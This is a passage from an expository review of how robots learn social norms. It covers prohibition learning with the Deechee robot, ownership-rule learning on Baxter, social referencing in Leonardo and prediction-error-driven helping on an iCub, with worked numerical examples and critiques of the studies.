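The percentages are approximate. They cover both narrow prohibitions and general rules ("You can't have this one"). The coders found 265 of these in total, but the table of timings adds up to 312. The surplus comes from three participants, and comparing their counts with the rest of the supplement suggests that it lies in the cases without a push. After correcting for this, about 36% of cases had no push, and in about 21% the words were spoken during a push. The robot still has a poor set of examples to learn from. Across all the prohibitions and rules, the supplement lists a positive state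 147 times and a negative one 144 times.

Interpretations were much better timed, because the robot's frown prompted them. In both experiments, the robot was in a negative state during about two thirds of them and in a positive state during less than a tenth. Participants were attributing dislikes to the robot that existed only as numbers in a table. Förster and Althoefer (2021) later argued, in *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition*, that such mistaken attributions can help a robot learn to talk.

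An example shows how a badly timed "no" does its damage. In the first session the heart had a positive value and the square a negative one, and both had the same values again in the fourth. Suppose that in the first session the heart was forbidden. The robot might then have stored "no" in any of these ways:

| What the participant did | Robot's behaviour | Box | Affective value | Push on arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
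| Held the heart out of reach and said "No, you can't touch that" | reaching | heart | positive | no |
| Pushed the arm back and then said "No!" | reaching | heart | negative | yes |
| Saw the robot turn away and said "No, you don't like it" | turning away | square | negative | no |

In the fourth session nothing is forbidden. When the participant offers the heart, Deechee smiles and reaches for it, which matches the top row exactly. The participant has probably also said "heart" in this situation, so the robot may say that word first. The program then blocks "heart", and the robot says "no" while smiling and holding out its hand for the box. When the participant offers the square, Deechee turns away, which matches the bottom row, and here "no" is appropriate.

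The program made things worse by setting the lowest speech threshold for positive affective values, so Deechee talked most when "no" was least likely to fit.

Förster and colleagues count the middle row as helpful because it ties "no" to a negative state, but it may help less than they suppose. It differs from the row where the robot turns away from the square in three components (behaviour, box and push), but from the row where the robot reaches happily for the heart in only two (affective value and push). If the matching gave every component equal weight, even a perfectly timed prohibition would be more likely to produce a "no" over the heart than over the square. How much this mattered depends on the weight the program gave each component.

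### Three possible repairs

The researchers then asked how a child could learn from prohibitions if parents, too, often say "no" without touching the child. In amateur videos they found of parents forbidding things, some parents only spoke, and the child became upset anyway, while others spoke and then quickly held the child back. There were too few videos to tell which is more typical. Förster and colleagues suggest three ways words alone might come to frustrate a child, each of which could be built into a robot.

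A child may obey the word "no" because it has learned from earlier occasions that it will be physically restrained and that resisting is useless. Or, without ever having been restrained, it may hear from the parent's tone of voice that the parent is displeased, know from daily life that the parent can always intervene, and work out that it won't get what it wants. The remaining possibility is emotional contagion, in which an angry voice spoils the child's mood without any reasoning about goals.

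Contagion would make the associative learner workable, because the word and the bad mood would occur together. The researchers think the other two would not, because both require a learner that has goals, knows how likely its actions are to reach them, and considers what another person will probably do. They therefore recommend reinforcement learning, with frustration arising whenever another agent keeps the robot from reaching an object for a certain time. They are confident that this would improve the robot's use of negation, but they did not test it in the experiments.

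This is too harsh on associative learning. What makes a robot frustrated is separate from how it learns words. If the designers had made the affective value turn negative when a box stayed out of reach, the same nearest-neighbour program would have stored many of those "no"s with a negative state. Some would still have come before the state turned negative, but the program could also have linked each word to the robot's state in the few seconds after it. Neither change requires rewards or planning. According to the preprint itself, the robot's motivational system was probably too limited.

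As Förster and colleagues point out in the paper on the rejection experiment, psychologists use "associative learning" for processes that already involve reinforcement, whereas computer scientists often use it to mean simply pairing things that occur together. A child who has often heard "no" just before a restraining hand could come to dislike the word through ordinary conditioning, which a psychologist would call associative. The experiment is good evidence against pairing words only with what happens at the same instant, but it is much weaker evidence about associative learning in the wider sense.

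Better data on children could narrow down the explanations. If children are usually upset before they hear "no", simple pairing of the word with the emotion might be enough. If they become upset afterwards, the length of the delay would help show why, since an emotional reaction to a tone of voice should be faster than an inference about what the parent will do. This would require recordings of parents and children that are accurate to a few tenths of a second, and the researchers knew of none.

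### How much the numbers can bear

The comparison between the experiments includes few participants. Some robots produced no negative utterances in the last two sessions, which leaves seven participants in the rejection experiment and nine in the prohibition experiment. The stricter criterion leaves five and six. The share of each robot's negative utterances that were apt after prohibitions ranged from 0% to 100%, though the extremes come from robots that said very little. One participant in the rejection experiment later admitted to speaking unnaturally on purpose to "win the teaching game".

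The judgments of aptness are also shaky. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.74 for sorting the participants' utterances, but only 0.41 to 0.46 for judging whether the robot's utterances were apt and what kind of negation they were. The coders often couldn't tell whether a "no" was a wrong answer in the naming game or a refusal to play. Deechee's deafness added to the problem, because people expect a reply within about a second and the robot spoke whenever a score happened to pass the threshold. Neither coder was consistently more generous, so the disagreement adds noise but doesn't obviously favour one experiment.

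The 30% and 68% scores are also hard to judge because nobody had measured how often toddlers use "no" appropriately. The researchers did not test a robot that said its stored words at random, which would have shown how many "no"s would be appropriate by chance.

Prohibitions also took up time, and participants in the prohibition experiment made only 173 negative interpretations, compared with 231 in the rejection experiment. They also stressed the negation word less often in them. The robot so had fewer good examples as well as more bad ones, and the design can't separate the effects of the two.

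Finally, adults may hesitate to push an expensive robot's arm, even after someone has shown them how. If so, they may have held boxes out of reach more often than parents would. Or perhaps people would rather move an object than restrain a child. The researchers couldn't tell which, so they don't regard Spitz's hypothesis as refuted.

### A word without a norm

Deechee learned when to say "no", with mixed success, but it did not learn to leave anything alone. Its program made it reach for every box with a positive value, and pushing or scolding could not change that. The Q-learner that took a colleague's mug at least lowered its estimate for doing so after a reproach, but Deechee had no such estimate. When it said "no" to itself while reaching for a forbidden box, its arm kept going unless somebody stopped it, so it would have failed even the test of avoidance, the weakest of the four.

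The robot also had no rule to find. The dots that marked a forbidden box faced the participant, so the robot couldn't see them, and the set of forbidden boxes changed between sessions. A learner could work out the rule behind a prohibition only if the rule were stable, clues to it were visible, and the learner compared cases where people object with cases where they don't.

The experiments offer a rare record of how untrained people forbid a robot things when nobody tells them what to say. Participants uttered about 80 prohibitions an hour while there were forbidden boxes. Dahl's mothers had about ten prohibition situations an hour, though a single situation can contain many prohibitions. The participants often spoke before any push, when their words could only refer to what the robot was about to do. They also stated general rules 65 times, but Deechee could keep only a single word from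 a sentence like "You can't have this one".

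## Learning ownership rules from corrections

Unlike Deechee's program, which had no place to store a rule, the system that Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) describe in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* can store rules. In their example, a house-cleaning robot reaches for a mug that looks unused, to take it to the sink, and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker is telling the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it shouldn't pick this mug up, and, by implication, that it shouldn't pick up anything else that belongs to Casey.

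A robot has to distinguish the claim that Casey owns the mug, the ban on the mug, and the rule about Casey's things, because they can change separately. If Casey gives the mug away, the claim is out of date and the ban probably lapses, but the rule still applies. A robot that had stored only the ban would keep avoiding the mug and might take Casey's umbrella.

### What the robot stores

The system's general rules can only forbid actions, and anything they don't forbid is allowed. For example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any` means the robot must not throw away an object that belongs to anyone it knows of. Rules can also depend on what the robot perceives, such as an object's colour or the area it lies in.

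Besides its rules, the system keeps a list of permissions, each of which allows or forbids one action on one object. It infers its rules from these permissions. The list also records exceptions, such as a favourite pencil that the robot must leave alone although it may handle the rest of Blake's belongings.

Finally, the system stores a probability of ownership for every pair of object and person. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people sometimes own things jointly. The system also uses them to apply its rules. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, then the ban on throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot keeps the wallet if that value is above a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 0.8, it would throw the wallet away, so a sensible user would choose a much lower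 threshold for throwing things away than for moving them aside. The value reflects doubt about who owns the wallet, but the system doesn't store how much the owner would mind, which Malle, Bello and Scheutz wanted a robot to store for every norm.

### From single corrections to rules

Standard programs for learning rules work through a large, fixed set of examples. A robot gets its examples one at a time, and its rules shouldn't change drastically with each one, so Tan and colleagues wrote an incremental version.

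When someone says "no" and no current rule explains why, the program starts from the widest possible rule, such as "never pick anything up", and adds conditions to it. It searches for a version that still covers the object in question but covers as few objects as possible that the robot may pick up. If the best version covers few enough of these, the program adds it to the rules and deletes any narrower rule it makes redundant. For example, once people have objected on behalf of Jake as well as Xuan, a broader ban on picking up anybody's things can replace a ban on picking up Xuan's.

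When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule. Suppose the robot has a rule against picking up anything owned, and someone lets it pick up Blake's stapler. The program looks for a category that includes the stapler and as few forbidden objects as possible, perhaps "owned by Blake", and exempts that category from the rule.

Permissions are essential to this method. After a single "no", a robot with no permissions on record might conclude that it must never pick anything up, because no example contradicts that rule. In some of the tests, the program also added its own permissions by storing its prediction as a confirmed example when nobody corrected it. This is safe in a simulation where every mistake is corrected. In an office, people may say nothing only because they weren't looking, and a robot that took Anna's mug unseen would record this as evidence that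 it may take mugs.

People can also state a rule outright. The program may then narrow the rule to fit the permissions on record, but it never widens it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. People leave out what the context supplies, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". But someone who wanted the robot to touch nobody's stuff would have said so. The wider rule may well be right too, though the robot has to learn it from examples involving other owners.

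### Wrong rule or unknown owner?

Suppose the robot has a rule against throwing away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a box it had classed as unowned. Either the box has an owner or the robot is missing a rule. Ideally, the program would compare the probabilities of all combinations of rules and owners. This requires a starting probability for every possible rule, and Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose one. They used a cutoff instead. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the program looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and changes its estimate of who owns the box.

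With fewer than ten permissions on record, a single conflict exceeds the 10% cutoff, so a newly installed robot always revises its rules first. After a hundred permissions, it can attribute ten conflicts to mistakes about ownership. This is roughly right, because rules that have predicted well deserve more trust. But the cutoff ignores what the robot knows about the particular box. If everyone in the office had just agreed that the box was rubbish, an unknown rule would explain the conflict better, however good the robot's record.

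When the rules stay as they are, the program applies Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives the box a 0.3 chance of having an owner, and its only rule is the one about owned things. An owned box is certainly forbidden, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. The box can be forbidden only if it is owned, so P(forbidden) is 0.3. P(owned | forbidden) is therefore (1 × 0.3) / 0.3 = 1, which means a single "no" makes the robot certain that the box has an owner.

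Now suppose there is also a rule against throwing away red things, and the light is so poor that the robot gives the box a 0.5 chance of being red, independently of whether anyone owns it. The probability that neither rule applies to the box is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so P(forbidden) is 0.65. The "no" now raises the probability that the box has an owner only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. The box is more likely to be red, with a probability of 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

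The certainty in the first case depends on assuming that people object only when a rule applies. If they also objected to 5% of unowned boxes for other reasons, the probability that the box is owned would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.90. A bare "no" also doesn't identify the owner. If the box is Anna's with probability 0.2 and, independently, Ben's with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of them owns it is 0.28. After the "no", the probabilities are about 0.71 for Anna and 0.36 for Ben.

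The starting probabilities come from what people have said about who owns what. For an object that nobody has claimed, a classifier for each person estimates the probability that the person owns it, based on the object's position, colour and when each person last handled it. Tan and colleagues use these estimates in the Bayesian step but never train the classifiers on its results. Otherwise the program would count its own conclusions as new evidence and become overconfident.

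### Results in simulation

All the numbers come from a simulated table with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and five had no owner. Blocks with the same owner lay close together, and owners handled their blocks about a hundred times as often as other people did. There were three rules to learn: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red ones. Tan and colleagues gave the program the correct permissions for some of the blocks and measured how accurately its rules then sorted acts into forbidden and allowed, averaged over 100 runs:

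| Robot's knowledge of owners | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| 40% to 80% certain | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |

(The paper's text gives the middle condition as 75% of the blocks, but its table gives 50%.) The program got its best score, 0.995, when it already had the answer for every block, so that score shows that it can summarize known answers as rules. Only the other columns involve prediction.

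A system that allows everything has an accuracy of 0.583, because it is right for about a quarter of the blocks on throwing away and about three quarters on each of the other two acts. A learner that ignored owners and colours, and learned only that throwing away is usually forbidden and the other acts usually allowed, would reach 0.75. In the hardest condition, the program's 0.761 is barely better. Its advantage is clearer in the F1 score, which rewards catching the real bans without inventing others. The program reached 0.519 there, while the simpler learner would average about 0.29.

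Tan and colleagues read the learned rules and found them generally close to the true ones when ownership was certain and the program had permissions for at least half the blocks. With less information or more noise, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the true ones. A robot using such rules may treat these 20 blocks correctly for the wrong reason and make mistakes with new blocks.

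In a more realistic test, the robot had to collect everything on the table or throw everything away, and it was corrected whenever it did something forbidden or held back from something allowed. It made about 6.3 mistakes per 20 blocks in both tasks, while a system that learns no norms would make 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. However, a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes in the second task, one for each unowned block, despite being useless. The number of mistakes therefore reveals little about how well the robot performs, because a needless refusal counts as much as throwing away someone's property.

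The Bayesian step has the least evidence behind it. After learning the owners of half the blocks, the program predicted the owners of the rest with an accuracy of 0.904 without the step and 0.897 with it. Tan and colleagues explain that the step added no information because the program received the owners along with the permissions. They report that the step finds the right owners when people give only permissions, but don't provide the figures.

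### On a real robot

Tan and colleagues also filmed the system running on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Told to clear a table, Baxter moves to throw away a red object, but a user, Xuan, stops it by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter finishes the job without touching the other red objects, which it correctly infers are also Xuan's. When another user, Jake, orders it to throw away one of Xuan's objects, it refuses and apologises. In a separate scene, Baxter learns from a few examples not to pick up anything that has an owner.

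The video shows that the parts work together on a physical robot, but it doesn't report how often the robot succeeds or fails, and the users seem to be two of the authors. It also shows a weakness in that Baxter believes Jake's claim to be the object's only owner and throws it away, whereas a person would at least wonder why Jake hadn't mentioned this before.

The classifiers would also find ownership harder to predict in real homes than on the simulated table, because people borrow things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, point out that a child using a computer may have borrowed it from a parent. They told a language model each person's role in a simulated household and who had used what, and had the robot ask about objects whose ownership was uncertain. It identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects, though it could ask as many questions as there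 were objects. *COOL* (2026) describes a physical robot that works out who owns what in an office by watching people over a long period, without asking anyone. Both systems could give Tan and colleagues' robot better ownership estimates, but neither learns what ownership forbids.

### How far a correction should reach

"Don't, that's Casey's!" is an unusually helpful correction because it includes the reason. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that don't. A robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and someone says, "Not there." The person may object to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the old spot becomes acceptable if the problem was the laptop, but not if it was the edge.

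If their robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it reuses that verdict. Otherwise it combines three predictions, one from similar past scenes, one from about 1,800 candidate rules, and one from a simple statistical learner for rules that the candidates can't express. It weights each source by how well its predictions have matched earlier feedback. The robot learns nothing about what is acceptable from failed movements or from holding back, so it doesn't treat silence as consent.

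In tests on 150 simulated tabletops, the robot earned one point for an acceptable action and lost one for a wrong action. In new scenes, the combined method averaged 0.564 points per job, compared with 0.490 for memory alone. When scenes recurred, the averages were 0.650 and 0.597. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues had removed the true rule's entire family from the candidate rules. The robot could therefore benefit from rules that were only approximately right.

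It did badly when the rule changed without notice. In recurring scenes it kept relying on verdicts given under the old rule and scored 0.298, slightly below memory alone, while a robot that knew the new rule would have scored close to 0.9. Tan and colleagues' 10% cutoff could cause the same problem. A robot with hundreds of old permissions would need dozens of conflicts before it reconsidered its rules, and until then it would respond to each new "no" by wrongly inferring that someone owned the object.

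### How people teach norms

These systems learn from simulated feedback or from a few demonstrations by their designers. Bertram Malle's group at Brown University has studied what other people know about norms and how they would pass them on. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a beach and gave them a minute to list what people should do there or what they are not allowed to do. Participants listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place. Of the most frequently named prescriptions, 87.5% were each specific to one place, compared with 46% of the prohibitions.

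The researchers then asked 100 other people whether particular norms applied in a given place. More than 90% recognised the prescriptions that belonged there, and about half also accepted prescriptions from elsewhere. The difference was much smaller for prohibitions, with about 80% recognising those that belonged and 70% accepting those from elsewhere. People were also slower to judge prohibitions. The smaller difference suggests that a robot could apply a prohibition learned in one room to another room more confidently than it could a prescription. But a system that learns only prohibitions may have a problem, because Malle and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to teach prescriptions.

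Malle and colleagues' remedy is a "norm learning game". The robot starts with norms collected from the community it will work in and proposes what it would do, first in text and later in virtual reality. People correct it before anything can go wrong. A teacher can tell a robot nurse that it has mistaken where it is, that it has missed a norm, or that one norm matters more than another. Tan and colleagues' system could use only some of these corrections, because its rules have no degrees of importance. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested their design when they published it.

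Later studies from the group examined how people teach robots. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting. At each step they could tell it what to do or evaluate what it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both. They switched between the two depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that the choice also depends on how much the teacher has come to trust the robot. A robot that can learn only from instructions, or only from evaluations, would therefore miss part of the teaching that most people offer.

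Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, wrote a program that learns from both instruction and evaluation. It had to reach a goal on a grid of 50 cells without entering cells of forbidden colours. More instruction led to fewer violations, and more evaluation made the program reach the goal more often. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise. The teachers were other programs, which mixed the two kinds of feedback at random. Hsiung and colleagues expect human teachers to do better because people choose between the two for a reason, but they did not test this.

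### What was learned and what was built in

In Tan and colleagues' system, the robot learned who owned what and which acts were forbidden on whose things. The designers supplied everything needed to express these facts: the relation "owned by", the labels "forbid" and "allow", the list of acts, and the perceptual clues to ownership. They also made the robot check its rules and permissions before acting, so it didn't have to learn to take them into account. Much of Rolf, Crook and Steil's roadmap, by contrast, concerns how a robot could come to heed people at all.

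The supplied vocabulary makes the learning problem much easier. Without "owned by", the rule learner could have found that people object when it touches blocks on the left side of the table, but that rule would work only until somebody moved a block. Hsiung and colleagues' program also depends on its designers, because it can learn a value for each colour only if they have specified that colours matter.

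Roesler and Bagheri's *Unsupervised Online Grounding for Social Robots* (2021) takes a small step towards robots that learn the vocabulary too. Its long-term aim is to let robots learn norms by reading about them, which requires them to understand the words first. The program received recordings of actors' voices paired with sentences such as "She is very angry", and linked each word to the category it most often occurred with. Nobody told it what the words meant, but the categories came from classifiers trained on labelled recordings, and the emotion classifier was right only 59.6% of the time. After 312 simulated situations, the program had about 15 correct links and 13 false ones. With perfect emotion labels, it had 22 correct links and one false one.

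The words concerned emotions, their intensity and gender, so the experiment grounded no norms. The method would also be harder to apply to "Casey's", because no sensor detects ownership, whereas a microphone picks up anger fairly directly. A robot that linked words to what occurs with them would probably learn that "Casey's" means near Casey or recently in Casey's hands, and would then mistake borrowers for owners. Owners differ from borrowers largely in what other people will let them do, so a robot would have to learn the word partly from people's objections. None of these experiments attempted that. Large models learn the word "owner" from text instead. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of such models in household situations, found cases where they followed a house rule when told it applied and the reverse rule when told that one applied.

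Although much of its knowledge is built in, the system does better than Deechee on the tests of acquisition. It avoids what people have forbidden. In simulation, it extends rules to new blocks and allows for exceptions, as long as the blocks resemble those it has learned from. In a video, Baxter clears a table and leaves Xuan's things alone, although the order doesn't mention them. This is unprompted compliance, but only in a demonstration, and the robot is built to always consult its rules.

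The rules the program learns are still not quite norms. It stores a ban in the same form whether the whole office insists on it or only Xuan does, so it can't distinguish a norm from one person's wish. The rules also apply to only the robot's own actions. Baxter can refuse Jake's order to throw away Xuan's block, but it can't represent that Jake shouldn't throw the block away himself.

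## Robots that learn from emotional reactions, and robots that help unrewarded

Tan and colleagues' robot started with a vocabulary for rules. Other researchers have built systems that contain nothing resembling a rule, only links between faces and affective states, predictions of what someone will do next, or an internal balance to maintain. An observer might well think some of these systems have good manners, because they avoid an object when a person frowns at it, finish what someone else has started, or feed a partner even though this leaves them worse off.

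### Looking at a face before touching the mug

Near the end of their first year, children begin to look at a parent's face before deciding what to do with an unfamiliar toy. Psychologists call this social referencing, which means using another person's emotional reaction to decide how to treat an unfamiliar object or situation. Social referencing is attractive for robotics because a person can react before the robot does any damage. Rolf, Crook and Steil thought a robot would need language to learn about acts it hasn't performed, but a frown might be enough to teach it about an act it is about to perform.

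In *Learning From and About Others*, Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2004) planned a way for Leonardo, an expressive robot, to learn the value of unfamiliar objects from people's facial expressions. Leonardo first learns to copy expressions by playing with people who copy its own. Each expression it copies then triggers the matching affective state through a built-in link. The designers took this idea from an experiment in which posing people's faces seemed to change how they felt. Replications have had mixed results, but the robot doesn't depend on them because its link is built in. Leonardo learns to associate the sight of a frown with a negative value. When something unfamiliar makes it uncertain, it looks at the person's face and gives the object the value it reads there. It explores objects with a positive value, avoids those with a negative one, and retains these values for later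 encounters.

Leonardo is looking at the person's face, not at the mug, when it reads the frown, so a program that linked the frown to whatever was in view would conclude that the person was bad. Leonardo therefore keeps a separate record of what the encounter is about. According to the MIT Media Lab's web page *Leonardo*, an object gains x votes for each time step in which the robot or the person looks at it. It loses y votes for each step in which it is not the focus, and z more if another object is. Leonardo treats the object with the most votes as the topic.

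Suppose x = 3, y = 1 and z = 2, and Leonardo and the person have both looked at the mug for ten steps, which gives it 30 votes. They then look at each other for four steps. The mug still has 26 votes, so a frown counts against the mug. If they had instead both looked at a stapler for six steps, the mug would have fallen to 12 votes and the stapler would have risen to 18, so the frown would count against the stapler.

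In *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (2005), Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal report that the robot Leonardo showed social referencing similar to that of infants. Their model combines three systems, for imitating faces, sharing attention and remembering the values of objects.

*Development of first social referencing skills* (Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister, 2014) describes a simpler design, in which a robot head makes facial expressions while a person mirrors them. The robot links the face it sees with its own internal state at the time, so nobody has to label expressions for it. Afterwards, the person's expression evokes the matching state, which the robot uses to decide whether to approach or avoid an object. The researchers stress that the robot doesn't need to know that the person is an agent. The person does have to mirror its expressions, though, because someone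 who laughed whenever the robot looked angry would teach it that laughter is a bad sign.

The two groups disagree about what social referencing requires. Breazeal and colleagues held that Leonardo had to attribute affective states to something outside itself to do social referencing, and that a robot which merely absorbs another's emotion can't cooperate as people do. The work with the robot head suggests that the first claim is too strong, at least for choosing between approach and avoidance. But the difference between absorbing an emotion and attributing it to someone matters for norms. A robot whose state turns negative at the sight of the mug has no record that it was Anna who objected, so it can't ask her permission or notice that she has changed her mind.

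### The thing or the act

A person may frown at an object or at what the robot is doing with it. *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning* tested both interpretations on a mobile robot coupled to a robotic head that recognised facial expressions. When the robot treated an angry face as information about a place, it learned to avoid that place very quickly, but this method seemed unsuited to teaching it to reach one. When it treated the experimenter's expression as feedback on its behaviour, it learned more slowly, but it could reach a chosen place from anywhere in its environment. This probably took longer because the robot had to learn a suitable movement from every starting point, whereas avoiding a place requires only one association.

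A robot can quickly learn from an emotional reaction to give an object a negative value, but this is often the wrong lesson when the reaction is about a norm. If Anna objects only to other people taking her mug, a robot that has given the mug a negative value would avoid it even when she asked for it.

A frown also doesn't show the reason for it. A robot that learns from frowns can give the same negative value to a hot pan, an ugly mug and a colleague's mug, although only the last involves a norm. People use context to tell such cases apart. *Shared knowledge in human robot interaction*, by the robot company LuxAI, describes an experiment in which 193 adults saw either a person or a robot react emotionally to objects. Whether the adults treated the reaction as shared knowledge about the object depended on whether the demonstrator was communicating with them. A robot could likewise give more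 weight to a frown directed at it than to one it happens to observe.

Robots of this kind can pass the avoidance test without ever having touched the object. They should also avoid the mug when Anna is out, because the value is attached to the mug whether or not she is watching. To show unprompted compliance, they would have to avoid it on an errand that gave them a reason to take the mug. They fail the extension test because a value attached to one mug doesn't protect Anna's umbrella, and if the robot spread the value to everything that looked similar, it would avoid the common mugs too. They can't pass the enforcement test either, because nothing in these systems concerns what other people do with the mug.

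Later work has made the skill more practical without changing this. *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces* (D'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues, 2025) deals with partly visible faces. *Social Referencing Disambiguation with Robot Mental Imagery for Domestic Service Robots* applies social referencing to ambiguities in a household robot's work.

The nearest counterpart in large models is preference training, which also turns people's reactions into lasting values. It can also be unclear what a reaction refers to, since a rater who prefers one answer to another doesn't indicate which sentence made the difference. Raters judge answers the model has already written, whereas Leonardo looks to a person for a reaction before it acts. An agent built on a large model can stop and ask before a doubtful step, which is closer to social referencing. But unless the agent saves the reply or its developers train on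 it, the agent loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

### Helping as a by-product of prediction

Children start to help at about 14 months, for example by handing an adult something the adult can't reach. One explanation is that they share the adult's distress and want to relieve it. In *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (2014), Baraglia, Nagai and Asada doubted that this fully explained the behavior. They cited one experiment in which 18-month-olds helped spheres with no human-like body, and another in which some autistic children helped with out-of-reach objects almost as well as other children. They proposed that a child predicts how an action will continue and acts when the prediction fails.

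Their program stores which actions have followed which, how often, and which objects each action requires. It predicts the most frequent next step that the objects present allow. If that step doesn't occur, an error grows with time. In the version that Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, used for a robot, the error is

E = P × (1 − e^−(t − T))

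where P is the probability of the predicted step, t is the time since the current step began and T is how long that step usually takes. The error is 0 until t exceeds T. When E passes 60% of P, the robot carries out the predicted step itself.

Suppose the robot has practised putting a ball in a box three times. Twice the box was open, and once the robot had to open it first. So "grasp the ball" has led to "put it in" twice and to "open the box" once. Now a person with full hands holds the ball in front of a closed box. Putting the ball in is the most frequent next step, but it requires an open box, so the program predicts "open the box", with P = 1/3. Once the person has taken longer than usual, the error starts to rise towards 1/3. It passes 60% of that value when 1 − e^−(t − T) = 0.6, which is about 0.9 seconds later if the program measures time in seconds. The robot then opens the box,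 and the person can drop the ball in. Baraglia notes that this looks like help, although the robot doesn't intend to help.

The 2014 version used a fixed threshold of 0.6 and reduced the error for steps it had rarely observed. In the same situation, its error could never exceed 1/3, so it would not have helped the person.

In simulation, the 2014 program observed interrupted actions after different amounts of training. With the least training, it acted in 9.5% of cases and never helped. With the most, it acted in 55% and helped in 19%, so about a third of its actions helped. When an action didn't help, the program had often predicted correctly that the person was about to grasp a ball, but had then grasped the ball itself. Bad predictions caused only a minority of the unhelpful actions.

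Baraglia's robot, an iCub, did better on an easier task. It had learned by practice that it could push a toy car and cover a marker. Then, over ten trials, five people from the laboratory who didn't know about the study reached for these objects without finishing the action. The robot completed the push in 80% of cases and the covering in 100%. The difference in perspective didn't matter for either action, because the effect is the same whoever performs it. When people reached as if to push the marker or cover the car, the robot did nothing, because it hadn't stored these actions after its own attempts at them had no effect.

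*State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2015) proposed that the robot predict states of the world instead of actions. If it expected the ball to end up touching the person's hand, it could reduce its prediction error by moving the ball there. This would probably turn much of the grabbing into handing over, but the paper gives only expected results.

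### Finishing the wrong thing

In one failure, a participant withdrew their hand and began a different action while the error was still rising, and the iCub completed the abandoned action. Its program doesn't distinguish between people who can't continue an action and people who have decided to stop.

The robot also doesn't distinguish a good action from a harmful one. If the closed box belongs to Anna, who has told everybody to keep out of it, the counts, the probability and the delay are unchanged, and the robot opens it. One of the interrupted actions in Baraglia's simulation was reaching for a switch. A trained program would complete the action by flipping the switch, even if that turned off a patient's ventilator. Predicting states instead of actions wouldn't help, because the robot would then predict that the switch will be off.

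With the fixed threshold of 2014, raising a robot among decent people could give some protection against its completing harmful acts. It would seldom see such acts and therefore seldom predict them, and an improbable step can't produce an error above 0.6. The 2016 rule removes that protection because it makes both the error and the threshold proportional to P. The robot therefore completes a one-in-a-hundred step after the same delay as a certain one, provided that nothing likelier is possible. Most harmful acts also consist of movements that people make all day, such as opening boxes and flipping switches.

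The claim that helping emerges from reducing prediction error is also questionable. A robot could instead reduce the error by looking away, or by learning to expect that people with full hands will fail, but the program allows neither. When the error passes the threshold, the robot can only perform the missing step, so the designers built in part of the helpfulness.

People don't necessarily want this kind of help. Baraglia later had 18 people arrange objects on a table with a two-armed robot that helped either when its prediction error was high, whenever it could, or only when asked. The robot performed best when it helped whenever it could, but participants preferred being in control to having the robot help in response to prediction error.

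The robot acts without being asked, which resembles unprompted compliance, but no norm guides what it does. It fails the test of avoidance because scolding it wouldn't change its counts. It can apply its knowledge to new situations, but it can't learn exceptions such as Anna's box. It also can't enforce norms, because its error grows when an expected step is missing, not when someone does something others would object to.

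Large models have a closer counterpart to this mechanism than to social referencing. Pretraining also reduces prediction error, but it adjusts the network to fit the text, whereas the robot changes the world to fit its prediction. Like the robot, a model that has had only pretraining will continue what someone else has started. It will continue half a recipe, and it may continue half a plan for a burglary just as readily. Developers use further training partly to prevent this. Unlike Baraglia's graph, the large model's training text also contains objections to burglary.

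### Feeding a partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) give simulated agents a stake in how another agent is faring, which a robot can't tell from a frown or a stalled action. The agents are based on homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal state within a range compatible with life. Each agent has an energy level to maintain, and its reward is the reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far the level is from where it should be. An agent's drive can depend on how well another agent is doing, whereas the need for company that Rolf, Crook and Steil proposed depends on how much attention others pay to the robot.

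The first simulation follows experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a partner who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until it does. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. The feeder had only its own need, could also observe the partner's energy, had its drive coupled to the partner's, or had both the observation and the coupling. With coupling, the feeder's total drive is

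D = D_feeder + 0.5 × D_partner

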